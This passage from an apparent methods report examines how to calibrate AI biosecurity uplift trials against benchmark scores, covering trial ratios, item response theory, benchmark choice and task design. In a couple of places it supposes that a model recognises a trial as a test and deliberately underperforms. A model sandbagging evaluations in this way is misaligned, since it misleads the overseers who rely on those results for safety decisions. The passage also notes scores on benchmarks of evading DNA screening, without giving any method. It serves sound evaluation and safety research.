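| Acquisition plans, Sonnet 3.7 card | Sonnet 3.7 | 2.1 | Yes |
| Acquisition plans, Claude 4 card | Sonnet 3.7 | 1.5 | No |
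| | Sonnet 4 | 1.7 | No |
| | Opus 4 | 2.5 | Yes |
| Virus reconstruction, Opus 4.5 card | Sonnet 3.7 | 1.32 | Not listed |
| | Opus 4 | 1.82 | Not listed |
| | Opus 4.5 | 1.97 | Not listed |
| Later assessment | Opus 4.6 | Slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5 | Not listed |
| Later assessment | Mythos Preview | No plan both highly uplifted and likely to succeed | Not listed |

Sonnet 3.7 has three different ratios here and Opus 4 has two, which explains why secondary sources can disagree about the same model. Opus 4's ratio is 2.5 for acquisition plans and 1.82 for virus reconstruction. The participants, the task and the marking all differed, and any of these could change the ratio, so neither figure is a correction of the other.

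The two acquisition results for Sonnet 3.7 are more troubling, because the model and the type of task were the same but the ratio was 2.1 in one trial and 1.5 in the next. Sonnet 4's ratio in the later trial was 1.7, so the difference between the two Sonnet 3.7 results is three times the difference between the models within that trial. If a designer took each model's result from its own system card, uplift would seem to have fallen from 2.1 for Sonnet 3.7 to 1.7 for Sonnet 4, even though it rose within the later trial.

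Comparisons within a trial are safer than comparisons between trials. If a trial's arms shared one control group, dividing one arm's ratio to control by another's cancels out the control group's score. On that assumption, people with Opus 4 scored 67% higher than people with Sonnet 3.7 on acquisition plans and 38% higher on virus reconstruction, though the size of both leads is uncertain.

Vaccaro and colleagues could list no sample size for any of the trials that produced these ratios. For two other Anthropic trials they list eight and ten people per condition. A rough calculation shows what samples of that size would mean. Suppose each arm had ten people, and the standard deviation of their scores was 40% of the mean. The standard error of the logarithm of the ratio between two arms would be

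√(0.4²/10 + 0.4²/10) ≈ 0.18.

People with Opus 4.5 scored about 8% higher than people with Opus 4. Under these assumptions, the 95% interval for that comparison would run from about 24% lower to 54% higher, which is too wide to tell the two models apart. Such a trial also could not establish whether Opus 4.5 was above or below a ratio of 2, which Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign.

### The dip after Opus 4.5

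*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* sets the virus results beside approximate VCT scores of 35% for Opus 4, 38% for Opus 4.5 and 42% for Opus 4.6. This is almost a small calibration curve, and it shows how fragile one would be. A line through the first two models has a slope of 0.05 per percentage point:

(1.97 − 1.82) / (38 − 35) = 0.05.

The line predicts a ratio of about 2.17 for Opus 4.6, but the assessment found it slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5, with more critical errors. The slope is also very sensitive to errors in the benchmark scores. If each of the first two scores is off by up to one point, the true difference between them could be anywhere from one to five points, and the slope anywhere from 0.15 to 0.03.

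*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* suggests that the dip may be noise, since Anthropic gave no confidence intervals and the samples were small. The model may instead have recognised the trial as a test and given less help than it could have. More testing with the same model would reduce the noise but would not correct for withheld help. Noise can move points on a curve up or down, whereas withheld help would lower measured uplift most in the models that are best at recognising tests.

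A third possibility is that the VCT does not measure what made Opus 4.5 helpful to experts. The score rose by about four points while the help, by this judgement, declined slightly. Whatever the explanation, a designer should not drop Opus 4.6 from a fit just because it departs from the trend. Doing so would make the curve look more accurate than it is.

The evidence on Mythos Preview is even harder to use. The assessment found no plan that was both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. That is relevant to a safety decision, but it doesn't determine the average ratio of assisted to unassisted scores. If the plans started out poor, a model could double the typical score without producing a workable plan.

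### Trials by other organisations

OpenAI ran a trial with GPT-4 in which 100 people worked on research tasks related to creating a biological threat. Vaccaro and colleagues list 25 people per condition and a ratio of 1.15, which was not significant. The trial is the only one in their table with public data. Because it used one known model, it could supply a point near the lower end of a dose-response curve. However, its tasks differed from Anthropic's, and it didn't test a second model, which would be needed to estimate a slope.

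The research institute RAND asked 15 teams, four to six per condition, to plan biological attacks. The ratio was 0.94, again not significant. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* lists this result for GPT-4o, beside a VCT score of about 30%. That pairing cannot be right, because RAND published the trial in January 2024, months before OpenAI released GPT-4o. RAND called its models only A and B, so nobody outside RAND can match either one to a benchmark score.

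Meta tested whether its Llama 3 models helped people plan chemical or biological attacks and found no significant effect, but it did not publish an uplift ratio. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* describes the uplift from GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, only as "modest".

Laboratory trials are even scarcer. Hong and colleagues, citing earlier work by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and others, describe them as rare and either short or very small, with ten people or fewer. Active Site has said it will repeat its trial. A repeat could supply a usable data point if it assigned at least one arm to a single model, but letting participants choose among models again would produce the same problem as in the first trial.

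### Which results can join a fit

Because trials differ in their tasks, participants and marking, a fit should allow each one its own baseline. A simple version is

*U*<sub>ij</sub> = *a*<sub>j</sub> + *b* *s*<sub>i</sub> + error,

where *U*<sub>ij</sub> is the ratio for model *i* in trial *j*, *s*<sub>i</sub> is the model's benchmark score, *a*<sub>j</sub> is the baseline for the trial and *b* is the slope. In this equation a trial with only one model says nothing about the slope, since *a*<sub>j</sub> can take whatever value makes the line pass through its single point. At least two models in the same trial are necessary.

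Only two of the trials described here, both by Anthropic, meet that condition with published ratios. The acquisition trial tested Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, and the virus trial tested Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, giving six results from four models. Fitting two baselines and a slope leaves three degrees of freedom, and the results within each trial are not independent if the arms shared a control group. The equation also assumes that both tasks have the same slope, which is doubtful because Opus 4 exceeded Sonnet 3.7 by 1.0 on acquisition plans but by only 0.5 on virus reconstruction. A designer could use these results to make a provisional estimate of the slope on written tasks, with wide error, but not to predict success in a laboratory.

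Anthropic's first acquisition trial can contribute to the fit in a limited way. It tested only one model, Sonnet 3.7, but the next trial of the same kind tested that model again. The model's result changed from 2.1 to 1.5, which gives a rough idea of how much results vary between trials. A fit that ignored this variation would understate its error. OpenAI's trial cannot provide such an estimate because no other trial repeated its tasks with GPT-4.

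The Active Site trial, the trial by Zhang and colleagues, and the judgement on Opus 4.6 can only bound a dose-response curve. A fit can include the judgement that Opus 4.6's ratio was probably below Opus 4.5's without inventing a number for it. The Active Site control arm also provides an estimate of how often novices succeed without AI, which a new trial with the same laboratory tasks could use. Only four of the arm's 76 participants reported using AI tools for the study, and excluding them changed none of the conclusions.

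RAND's trial is unusable because the models it tested are unidentified, and Meta's is unusable because it has no published ratio. The finding on Mythos Preview has no ratio either, and it does not show whether the model helped more or less than its predecessors. Two more Anthropic trials are unusable because they also lack a published ratio. In one, 24 people worked on acquiring an infectious virus, and in the other, 30 people answered questions about weapons risks. Vaccaro and colleagues list both results as not significant but give no data.

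A curve fitted only to trials with published ratios would probably predict too much uplift. The trials without ratios that Vaccaro and colleagues list all had non-significant results, and the ratios Anthropic published include its largest effects. The developers could correct this by releasing the average score in each arm, even for trials that found no significant effect.

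## Putting models on one capability scale

The simplest way to place a model on the horizontal axis of a calibration curve is by the percentage of benchmark questions it answers correctly. However, that percentage also depends on the questions, so percentages from different sets of questions are not comparable.

### Problems with raw percentages

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score too high for it to distinguish between them. Saturation usually takes one to three years, according to *Interpreting ECI* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The ceiling can be below 100%, so a model that scores 85% on some benchmarks may already have reached it. Justen found that models levelled off well below full marks on PubMedQA (questions about biomedical papers) and on the biology parts of MMLU (a broad academic exam) and WMDP (a test of hazardous knowledge). Errors in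 the questions or answer keys may account for some of the missing points.

Equal gains in percentage points also don't represent equal gains in capability, because the last few points are usually the hardest to gain. One way to allow for this is to convert a score *p* to log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). On that scale, a rise from 50% to 60% is about as large as a rise from 90% to 93%.

Guessing raises scores more on some tests than on others. If a model can answer a share *k* of four-option questions without guessing and guesses on the rest, it scores *k* + (1 − *k*)/4 on average. A score of 40% then means it can answer only 20% of the questions without guessing. On the VCT, where guessing rarely works, a model would need to answer almost 40% without guessing to get the same score.

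Even two scores on "the VCT" may come from different questions. Beam scored 52% on the text-only part, whereas SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra about 61% on the full test, which includes images. The roughly nine-point gap therefore doesn't measure the difference in capability between them. SecureBio, the non-profit that developed the VCT, also has a second version that is harder to pass by shortcuts.

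### Item response theory

Schools have a similar problem when pupils sit different versions of an exam. Many testing organisations solve it with item response theory (IRT), which estimates the ability of each test-taker and the properties of each question, or item, together. In the two-parameter version, the chance that a model of ability θ answers an item correctly is

*P*(θ) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*a*(θ − *b*)</sup>).

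Here *b* is the item's difficulty and *a* its discrimination. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), a paper on educational data, explains difficulty as the ability at which a test-taker has a 50% chance of success. Discrimination is the steepness of the curve around that point. On an item with high discrimination, test-takers slightly below that ability almost always fail and those slightly above it almost always succeed. For multiple-choice questions, a third parameter can keep the curve from falling below the probability of guessing correctly.

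Suppose that model A has an ability of 0 and model B an ability of 1, and that both answer three items.

| Item | *a* | *b* | A's chance | B's chance | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1.5 | −3 | 98.9% | 99.8% | 1 |
| Well placed | 1.5 | 0.5 | 32.1% | 67.9% | 36 |
| Vague | 0.3 | 0.5 | 46.3% | 53.7% | 7 |

The easy item hardly separates the models, because both almost always get it right. The well-placed item has a difficulty midway between their abilities and separates them by 36 points. The vague item is equally difficult but discriminates poorly, perhaps because its wording is ambiguous. A very hard item would be as uninformative as the easy one, since both models would fail it.

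On these three items, A would score 59% on average and B 74%. With seven more items like the easy one, they would score 87% and 92%. The gap shrinks from 15 points to 5, although neither model has changed. IRT would still place A at 0 and B at 1, apart from sampling error.

The size of that error depends on which items the model answered. An item contributes *a*²*P*(1 − *P*) to the test's information about a model. For model A, this is 0.49 for the well-placed item and 0.024 for the easy one, so one well-placed question is worth about 20 easy ones. As Smarter Balanced's *Chapter 2 Reliability, Precision, and Errors of Measurement* explains for American school tests, the standard error of an ability estimate is

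SE(θ) = 1 / √*I*(θ),

where *I*(θ) is the sum of the items' information. Fifty well-placed items would give model A's ability a standard error of 0.20. Fifty easy ones would give 0.90, almost the whole distance between A and B. A designer should report this error for every model, because it also affects the slope of the calibration curve.

IRT was built for people, and AI models fit its assumptions less well. One assumption is that, among test-takers of equal ability, those who get one item right are no more likely than the others to get another right. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) notes that this assumption can be doubtful for AI benchmarks. The assumption would fail if five questions used the same figure, since a model that misread the figure would probably get all five wrong.

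There are also far fewer models than pupils. The VCT has 322 questions, so the two-parameter formula needs 644 item parameters, but Justen's comparison had only 27 models, some of them closely related. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (2026) warns that AI benchmark data often do not meet the method's assumptions. A designer with few models can give every item the same discrimination, which halves the number of item parameters. Running each model ten times improves the estimate of its chance of answering each item correctly, but does not increase the number of models.

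### Anchor items

Hays, Morales and Reise point out in *Item Response Theory and Health Outcomes Measurement in the 21st Century* (2000) that IRT estimates stay the same only up to a linear transformation. The scale's zero and unit are therefore arbitrary, like those of Celsius and Fahrenheit, so two separate analyses can give the same model different ability estimates without either being wrong.

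Anchor items, which are questions that appear unchanged in both tests, solve this problem. Any difference between an item's two estimated difficulties shows how the scales differ. School systems such as California's routinely equate exams, or put them on a common scale, when they score them.

Suppose an old and a new biology benchmark share three anchor items. The items' difficulties are 0, 1 and 2 on the old benchmark's scale, and −0.8, 0.2 and 1.2 on the new one's. Every anchor is 0.8 lower on the new scale, so the designer adds 0.8 to each ability measured with the new benchmark. A model with an ability of 1.5 on the new scale has an ability of 2.3 on the old one. If the anchors were also spaced differently on the two scales, the designer would have to rescale the new abilities as well as shift them.

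Now suppose that the hardest anchor leaked into the training data of the newer models. They answer it easily, and its difficulty on the new scale drops from 1.2 to −0.9. The average shift becomes

(0.8 + 0.8 + 2.9) / 3 = 1.5,

which moves the same model from 2.3 to 3.0. Every model measured with the new benchmark rises by the same 0.7, even one that never saw the leaked question. If uplift increases with ability, the curve will then predict too much uplift for all of them.

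In this example the leak is easy to see because the other two anchors still agree on a shift of 0.8. Using the median shift instead of the mean would remove the error. A designer can also test for what Hays and colleagues call differential item functioning, where test-takers of equal ability have different chances of answering an item correctly depending on their group. Here the groups would be models trained before and after the item became public. Neither method would help if most of the anchors leaked together.

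Keeping anchor items private is therefore safer. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Max Fenkell of Scale AI says that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, so the company held out the questions of DualChem, its new chemistry benchmark. SecureBio also keeps several biology benchmarks private, according to its *2025 in Review*.

Models can also link two benchmarks, because a designer can run the same models on both. This would be harder with people, who get tired and remember the questions. The link lasts only while the older models remain available, so the set should include some with downloadable weights, which no developer can withdraw. Human trials also need anchors, which are tasks that stay the same from one trial to the next.

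### Which biology questions still separate models

*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee et al., RAND, August 2026) applied IRT to existing benchmarks to find out what AI can newly do. It found that many benchmark tasks no longer provide useful information, but harder tasks still separate the models. Recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that the researchers consider, on theoretical grounds, relevant to real-world risk.

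A total score would hide much of this progress, just as the seven easy items hid most of the gap between models A and B. If developers publish only a total, outsiders can't tell whether a two-point rise came from a few hard questions or from luck on many easy ones. Publishing the result for each item would solve this, and developers can do so without revealing the questions.

Study designers should not simply delete the uninformative tasks. A question that every current model answers correctly may still separate the weaker models at the lower end of the curve. It is also unproven that gains on the hardest questions matter for uplift. A novice may never get far enough to need the answers, in which case progress on those questions would raise a model's capability score without making it more helpful to novices.

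### Joining whole benchmarks

Researchers often have only a total score for each model and benchmark. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a project of Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, therefore treated each benchmark roughly as IRT treats an item. Their formula is

score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α<sub>b</sub>(*C*<sub>m</sub> − *D*<sub>b</sub>)),

where *C*<sub>m</sub> is the capability of model *m*, *D*<sub>b</sub> the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and α<sub>b</sub> the steepness of the benchmark's curve. The function σ is the same S-shaped curve as before, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

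The team fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs. Models scored on several benchmarks linked those benchmarks together, and the team dropped any model with results on three or fewer. To fix the scale, they gave WinoGrande, a common-sense benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a public version of the scale that instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 (medium reasoning effort) at 150.

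The scale is least certain for the hardest benchmarks. Few models do well on them yet, so most of their scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think the fit overestimates how difficult these benchmarks are. A biology scale that relied on one very new, very hard test would have the same weakness.

For biological uplift, a general scale may measure the wrong thing. Ho and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 2.22 and Claude Opus 4 at 2.26, both with extended reasoning. The best models gained about 0.55 a year, so a difference of 0.04 is about a month of progress. Yet in Anthropic's trial on acquisition plans, the uplift ratios were 1.5 for Sonnet 3.7 and 2.5 for Opus 4. A line through those points would have a slope of 25, and extending it by another year of progress would give a ratio of about 16. The trial's results may have been mostly noise, the models may have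 differed in a way that a general scale doesn't capture, or the settings may have differed between the trial and the benchmarks.

The same formula could combine biology benchmarks alone. That scale would rest on fewer scores, but it would measure something closer to the task. The models would also need to be tested consistently, because Ho and colleagues took many of their scores from outside sources that had run different models in different set-ups.

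### Which kind of test might predict uplift

There are still too few trials to establish which type of biology benchmark best predicts uplift, so study designers have to judge how closely each type resembles the interaction between a model and its user.

| Type of test | Example | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | WMDP | Recall facts |
| Troubleshooting | VCT | Explain problems that an expert describes |
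| Raw results | BioBasicsBench | Interpret unedited experimental data |
| Next step | LabBench | Choose an experiment from a laboratory's records |
| Agentic work | ABC-Bench | Complete a design or write working code |
| Novice asking | VCT in the trial by Zhang and colleagues | Answer whatever the novice asks |

Knowledge questions are easy to grade, but many are saturated. *LifeSciBench* (Liu, Ho and colleagues), which presents 750 research tasks written by experts, argues that most biology benchmarks use narrow questions of this kind, whereas real research is often ambiguous. Knowledge tests would still be useful for ranking weaker models.

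The VCT tests troubleshooting, which is closer to what a struggling novice needs, and models' scores on it can still rise. However, experts wrote its questions and chose which details of each failed experiment to include.

OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data. OpenAI chose raw data because charts and images selected for scientific papers may lack the ambiguity of daily laboratory work. A novice would have the same kind of data after a failed experiment. But a model's skill at reading raw data helps only users who share it, and many participants in the Active Site trial did not share images.

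Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) tested whether agents know what to do next in *LabBench*, which is unrelated to LAB-Bench. They gave five agents the records that a real laboratory had at a decision point and compared each agent's choice with the laboratory's. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, meeting about 41% of the grading criteria. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they knew the relevant facts, but a novice can't provide such hints, so a test of whether the model raises the important point by itself may predict uplift better than one that asks about it directly. With 20 tasks and one run of each, LabBench is too small for a precise scale, and the 95% interval for GPT-6 Astra runs from 34% to 48%.

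ABC-Bench tests agents on designing DNA fragments, writing code for a laboratory robot, and evading the screening that DNA suppliers use. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that every model tested beat the median expert on all three tasks. Part of that lead may reflect programming skill, since every task involved writing Python. Some models had perfect scores on the first two tasks, so those tasks can no longer distinguish between them. These models did worse on screening evasion.

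SecureBio also checked the robot task in a real laboratory. Code from o4-mini-high produced correctly assembled DNA in all three runs, with a human assistant passing messages and photographs to the model. This is better evidence of practical value than most benchmarks provide, but the robot did the manual work that novices find hard. Agentic scores should matter most in trials where participants can use agents and automated equipment. Even in those trials, it is unclear how to interpret a score. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's safety report for GPT-6.2 Astra, which describes a simulated multi-week laboratory project for which the company has no threshold for concerning uplift.

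A benchmark score comes closest to measuring uplift when a novice puts the questions to the model. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that novices using models scored 28% on the VCT in a study by Zhang and colleagues, while the latest models alone scored 55% to 61%. The novices used older models, so part of the gap comes from newer models being better. A fair comparison would test the same model with and without a novice.

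Recruiting real novices also takes time, which removes a benchmark's main advantage, speed. A second language model could play the novice instead, hundreds of times. But it would probably use the right technical terms, describe the problem clearly and keep going when a bored human would stop, so it could make the model being tested look more helpful than it is. Designers could compare the simulated novice's questions with chat logs from earlier trials before relying on it.

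For a trial in which novices use a chat model at the bench, troubleshooting and next-step decisions look like the best benchmark tasks, preferably with vague requests and untidy photographs. The designer should write down this hypothesis before seeing the uplift results.

### One score or several

A trial with only a handful of models is better off combining benchmarks whose scores rise together, even if they measure different abilities, because it can't estimate their separate effects precisely enough. If two predictors in a regression have correlation *r*, the variance of each coefficient is 1/(1 − *r*²) times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. A correlation of 0.95 makes the variance about ten times as large and the standard error about three times as large.

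A combined score is a better starting point than a single benchmark. Ho and colleagues tested how well their combined score predicted the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by the time people need for them. It explained 85% of the variation (on a logarithmic scale) among models held out of the fit, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. One benchmark, FrontierMath, reached 97%, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a measured task length. With so few models, some benchmark will often fit very well by luck, and one chosen for its fit will probably predict the next model less well.

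A combined score can also hide changes in what models are good at. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the VCT and slightly higher on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. The newer model did worse on two other biology tests and on a harder agentic test of screening evasion, where it scored 69.8% against its predecessor's 72.8%. Whether the dose rose or fell between those models depends on how the designer weights the tests.

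A practical compromise is to put the combined score on the axis and use the separate scores to flag models that the curve may not fit. One example would be a new model that does much better at troubleshooting than its combined score predicts, even if that score is well within the range the trial covered.

### Scoring the model that participants receive

The benchmark should test the same configuration that participants receive, including the exact version, any instructions added by the developer or trial team, the tools, the reasoning setting and the safeguards. A model's name alone doesn't identify the dose, because scores can vary between configurations. SecureBio tested four variants of GPT-6.2 Astra that shared an underlying model but had different safeguards, and their VCT scores ranged from about 59% to 62%, a spread as wide as the improvement over GPT-6 Astra.

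Safety testing and calibration call for different elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and training that draw out a model's ability. Safety testers want to know the most a model can do, and OpenAI advised SecureBio on how to elicit this. Novices won't prompt as skilfully. If expert prompting added the same amount to every model's ability, fitting the curve would account for the difference, but it may help some models more than others. A developer can run the benchmark twice, with the ordinary set-up for the curve and the best one for its safety assessment. Neither run would correct for a model that deliberately underperforms when tested.

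The model should also have the same tools in the benchmark run as in the trial. If it can search the web in the trial, the benchmark run should allow searching too, but the team must then check that the benchmark answers are not online.

More reasoning usually raises scores, but it takes time. Justen found that the extended reasoning modes of o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically improved their results, while asking models to think step by step made little difference. In the LabBench study, Opus 5.5 needed a median of about 35 minutes per task to match what GPT-6 Astra achieved in 5. A participant working with live cells may not want to wait that long, so a study arm that uses a slow reasoning setting could show less uplift than the model's score suggests.

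Refusals can change a score more than any other setting. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 questions and answers 36 of the other 60 correctly. Its score is 36% if refusals count as failures and 60% if the testers leave them out. SecureBio leaves them out and says its scores therefore do not describe the help users get under production safeguards. For a trial with those safeguards, refusals should count as failures because they give the participant no help.

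If the trial removes the safeguards, the benchmark should use the same unrestricted variant. Correcting a restricted model's score for refusals is a poor substitute because the refused questions are unlikely to be a random sample. The model may refuse mostly hazardous questions, and if those are also the hardest, the corrected score will be too high. Safeguards can also change late. One early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra refused 2.1% of screening-evasion requests, while the updated variant refused all of them.

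For open-ended answers, scores also depend on the grader. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* that their automated grader needed a more rigorous accuracy check. If a team replaces the grading model midway through a series, it should regrade some old answers with the new model to see whether the scale has moved.

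Repeated runs reduce the effect of chance in a model's answers. On a 322-question test, a model that scores 61% has a run-to-run standard error of at most 2.7 points from a single run and 0.9 points from the average of ten:

√(0.61 × 0.39 / 322) ≈ 0.027 and √(0.61 × 0.39 / 3,220) ≈ 0.009.

SecureBio ran its VCT tests at least ten times, which makes the scores precise enough that a three-point gain between two models is probably real for those 322 questions. The gain is less certain to hold for other virology questions, because rerunning the same questions doesn't make them more representative. Running the benchmark at both the start and the end of the trial is also worthwhile because it could reveal whether the developer changed the model in between.

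## Choosing the human tasks and keeping them comparable

Uplift, the vertical axis of the curve, depends on the tasks people attempt as well as on the model. The tasks have to resemble the activity of concern without being dangerous, and trials have to share some of them for their results to be comparable.

### Written plans, computer tasks and laboratory work

| | Written plans | Computer-based tasks | Laboratory work |
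|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Nobody carries out the plan | Good for design and coding, but no manual work | Closest to the real activity |
| Cost | Low, apart from expert graders | Low | High |
| Scoring | Experts' judgement | Usually an answer key | Instruments and fixed thresholds |
| Main safety problem | A good plan can itself be hazardous | Some answers can be hazardous | Materials and skills |

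Graders of written plans often disagree. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests a minimum level of agreement, such as an intraclass correlation above 0.70. At 0.70, about 70% of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the answers and the rest from the grading. A trial would then need about 1.4 times (1/0.7) as many participants as with perfect scoring.

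Graders may also recognise AI-assisted writing. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, participants with access to models wrote answers that were about 38 words longer and more often contained step-by-step lists. Graders who notice these differences can guess a participant's arm even if nobody reveals it, a problem that instrument measurements such as cell counts avoid.

Computer-based tasks with an answer key are easy to score consistently, but the answers can leak. In Zhang and colleagues' study, a few participants found questions from LAB-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on Humanity's Last Exam early.

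Laboratory work takes far longer. The Active Site trial offered each participant 156 hours of sessions, while the longest task in the trial by Zhang and colleagues allowed 13 hours. Righetti reported for METR (2026) that the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, which works out to an average of about $12,400 per participant.

If the curve is meant to predict success in a laboratory, the study has to measure the response on laboratory tasks. Cheaper tasks can run alongside them to show where a gain is lost, but their results need a separate curve.

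### Harmless stand-ins

Trial designers can't ask participants to make a dangerous pathogen, because success would create the hazard under study. Even a written answer could be dangerous if it leaked. Designers therefore use harmless stand-in tasks that require similar skills.

Hong and colleagues used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate, so completing all of them did not produce a dangerous virus. This made the trial safer but less realistic, because participants never had to join the steps into one project, obtain materials from suppliers or set up a laboratory. The cloning task was also simpler than real cloning often is. The trial understates the uplift from models if they help most with those missing parts, and overstates it if they help least there.

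Vaccaro and colleagues propose a way to judge how closely a stand-in resembles the task of concern. Experts rate each task from 0 to 1 on 18 features, such as complexity, the biology knowledge required, the tools needed and how easily others could detect the activity. For tasks with ratings *a* and *b*, and a weight *w* for each feature, the similarity is

*S* = Σ*w*<sub>k</sub>*a*<sub>k</sub>*b*<sub>k</sub> / (|Σ*w*<sub>k</sub>*a*<sub>k</sub>| × |Σ*w*<sub>k</sub>*b*<sub>k</sub>|).

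A second formula converts similarity into the probability that the stand-in is valid, meaning that uplift on it correlates well enough with uplift on the real task:

*P*(valid) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(0.75 + 1.59*S*)</sup>).

In one example, Vaccaro and colleagues compare designing a protocol for a harmless protein with planning how to acquire dual-use materials. They give a similarity of 0.78 and an 88% chance of validity. They present these numbers only as an illustration and leave the features, weights and coefficients to future research.

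The similarity formula needs repair before anyone uses it. Doubling every weight halves the similarity, because the weights appear once above the line and twice below it. With their ratings and a weight of 1 for every feature, the similarity is 0.06. With a weight of 1/18 for every feature, it is 1.08. The paper does not print the weights behind the 0.78, so nobody can reproduce it. Cosine similarity, a standard alternative, avoids the problem:

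*S* = Σ*w*<sub>k</sub>*a*<sub>k</sub>*b*<sub>k</sub> / √(Σ*w*<sub>k</sub>*a*<sub>k</sub>² × Σ*w*<sub>k</sub>*b*<sub>k</sub>²).

It gives 1 for identical ratings, whatever the scale of the weights, and 0.90 for the example with equal weights.

That 0.90 combines a similarity of 0.65 on the four features that describe risk with 0.99 on the other 14. A safe stand-in should differ from the real task in risk, so a designer may want to leave the risk features out of the comparison. But 0.99 seems too high for two tasks as different as designing a protocol and acquiring materials. The ratings cover general demands such as expertise and complexity, and omit much of what a person has to do.

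The formula for validity also has a problem, because with the illustrative coefficients it gives even a stand-in with zero similarity a 68% chance of being valid. The standard for validity is inconsistent as well. In the main text the threshold is an *R*² above 0.25, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5, but in the appendix it is a correlation of 0.25. A stand-in that only just met the lower standard would explain about 6% of the variation in uplift on the real task.

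Estimating the coefficients properly would require uplift results on the real task, which researchers can't safely obtain. They can test the method only on pairs of harmless tasks, for example by checking whether the models that help most with cell culture also help most with cloning. Applying the result to a dangerous task would still be an extrapolation. Until such tests exist, a list of the real task's steps, marking which ones the stand-in includes, would be more informative than a single similarity score.

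### Measures of uplift

The choice of measure can reverse the order of two tasks. The counts below come from the Active Site trial.

| | Cell culture | RNA quantification |
|---|---|---|
| Successes with models | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 8 of 77 (10.4%) |
| Successes without | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Difference | 13.6 points | 3.8 points |
| Risk ratio | 1.25 | 1.58 |
| Odds ratio | 1.79 | 1.65 |

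The models helped more with RNA quantification than with cell culture when measured by the risk ratio, the ratio of the two success rates. They seem to have raised success at RNA quantification by 58%, but that increase comes from three extra people succeeding. Among 1,000 novices, the same rates would mean about 38 more successes at RNA quantification and 136 more at cell culture. Neither result was statistically significant, and the 95% interval for the RNA risk ratio runs from 0.57 to 4.43.

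Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio partly because it has no units, so researchers can compare it across tasks. But the ratio depends heavily on how hard the task is. In cell culture, 55.3% of the control arm succeeded, so the ratio could not have exceeded 1.81 even if everyone with a model had succeeded. For RNA quantification, the limit was about 15.

Odds ratios have no such ceiling, so they are better for comparing tasks of different difficulty, but readers easily mistake them for risk ratios. The difference in success rates is the easiest measure to use in a decision because it shows how many more people would succeed.

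The ratio can't show how large the uplift is when nobody in the control arm succeeds. Suppose 4 of 77 people succeed with a model and none of 76 succeed without one. The ratio is infinite, but it would also be infinite if only one person with a model had succeeded, and a single success would occur in that arm about half the time even if the model made no difference. Zero successes among 76 people is also compatible with a true success rate of almost 4%, not far below the 5.2% observed in the model arm.

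A common remedy is to add half a success and half a failure to each arm, which gives a ratio of about 9. Adding a tenth of each instead gives about 40, so the ratio depends mostly on the size of the correction. The odds ratio has the same problem. The difference is still usable, at 5.2 percentage points with a 95% interval from about −0.6 to 12.6. Trial reports should include the counts for every arm so that readers can calculate any of these measures.

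Time saved can reveal a benefit when success rates are similar, but it is hard to average because some people never finish. Hong and colleagues counted those people as taking the whole study period, which gave the mean saving of about six days in cell culture. The median times were 31 days with models and 45 without, a saving of 14 days. The mean depends on the length of the study, so every repeat should allow the same time. The median cannot be calculated if fewer than half succeed, as happened in cloning, virus production and RNA quantification.

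### What pass-or-fail scoring misses

A participant who fails at the last step gets the same score as one who never starts. To measure how far participants got, Hong and colleagues divided four of the laboratory tasks into 22 steps, including starting the task, requesting materials, requesting the correct ones and producing a usable result. Participants with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps, although they had not done significantly better on any task as a whole.

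This looks stronger than it is, because the steps are not independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step has also passed the first four, so an early lead tends to persist. The researchers therefore fitted an odds ratio for getting further in each task. The estimated probability that the models helped ranged from 81% to 96%.

For cloning, a single odds ratio for the whole task hides a reversal between the early and final steps. Among participants with models, 22 produced at least one piece of DNA close to its target, and 12 of them went on to make both pieces exactly. In the control arm, 18 got that far and 14 finished. The models may have helped people get close but been less useful for the exact work at the end, which would fit with the incorrect sequences they often supplied. But the numbers are small, and the models may also have helped weaker participants reach the later steps.

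The furthest step each participant reaches is a good secondary outcome for a calibration study, because it includes data from everyone and may distinguish between models even when almost nobody finishes the task. Success should remain the main outcome, because people can nearly complete a task without succeeding, and the last step may be the one that stops novices.

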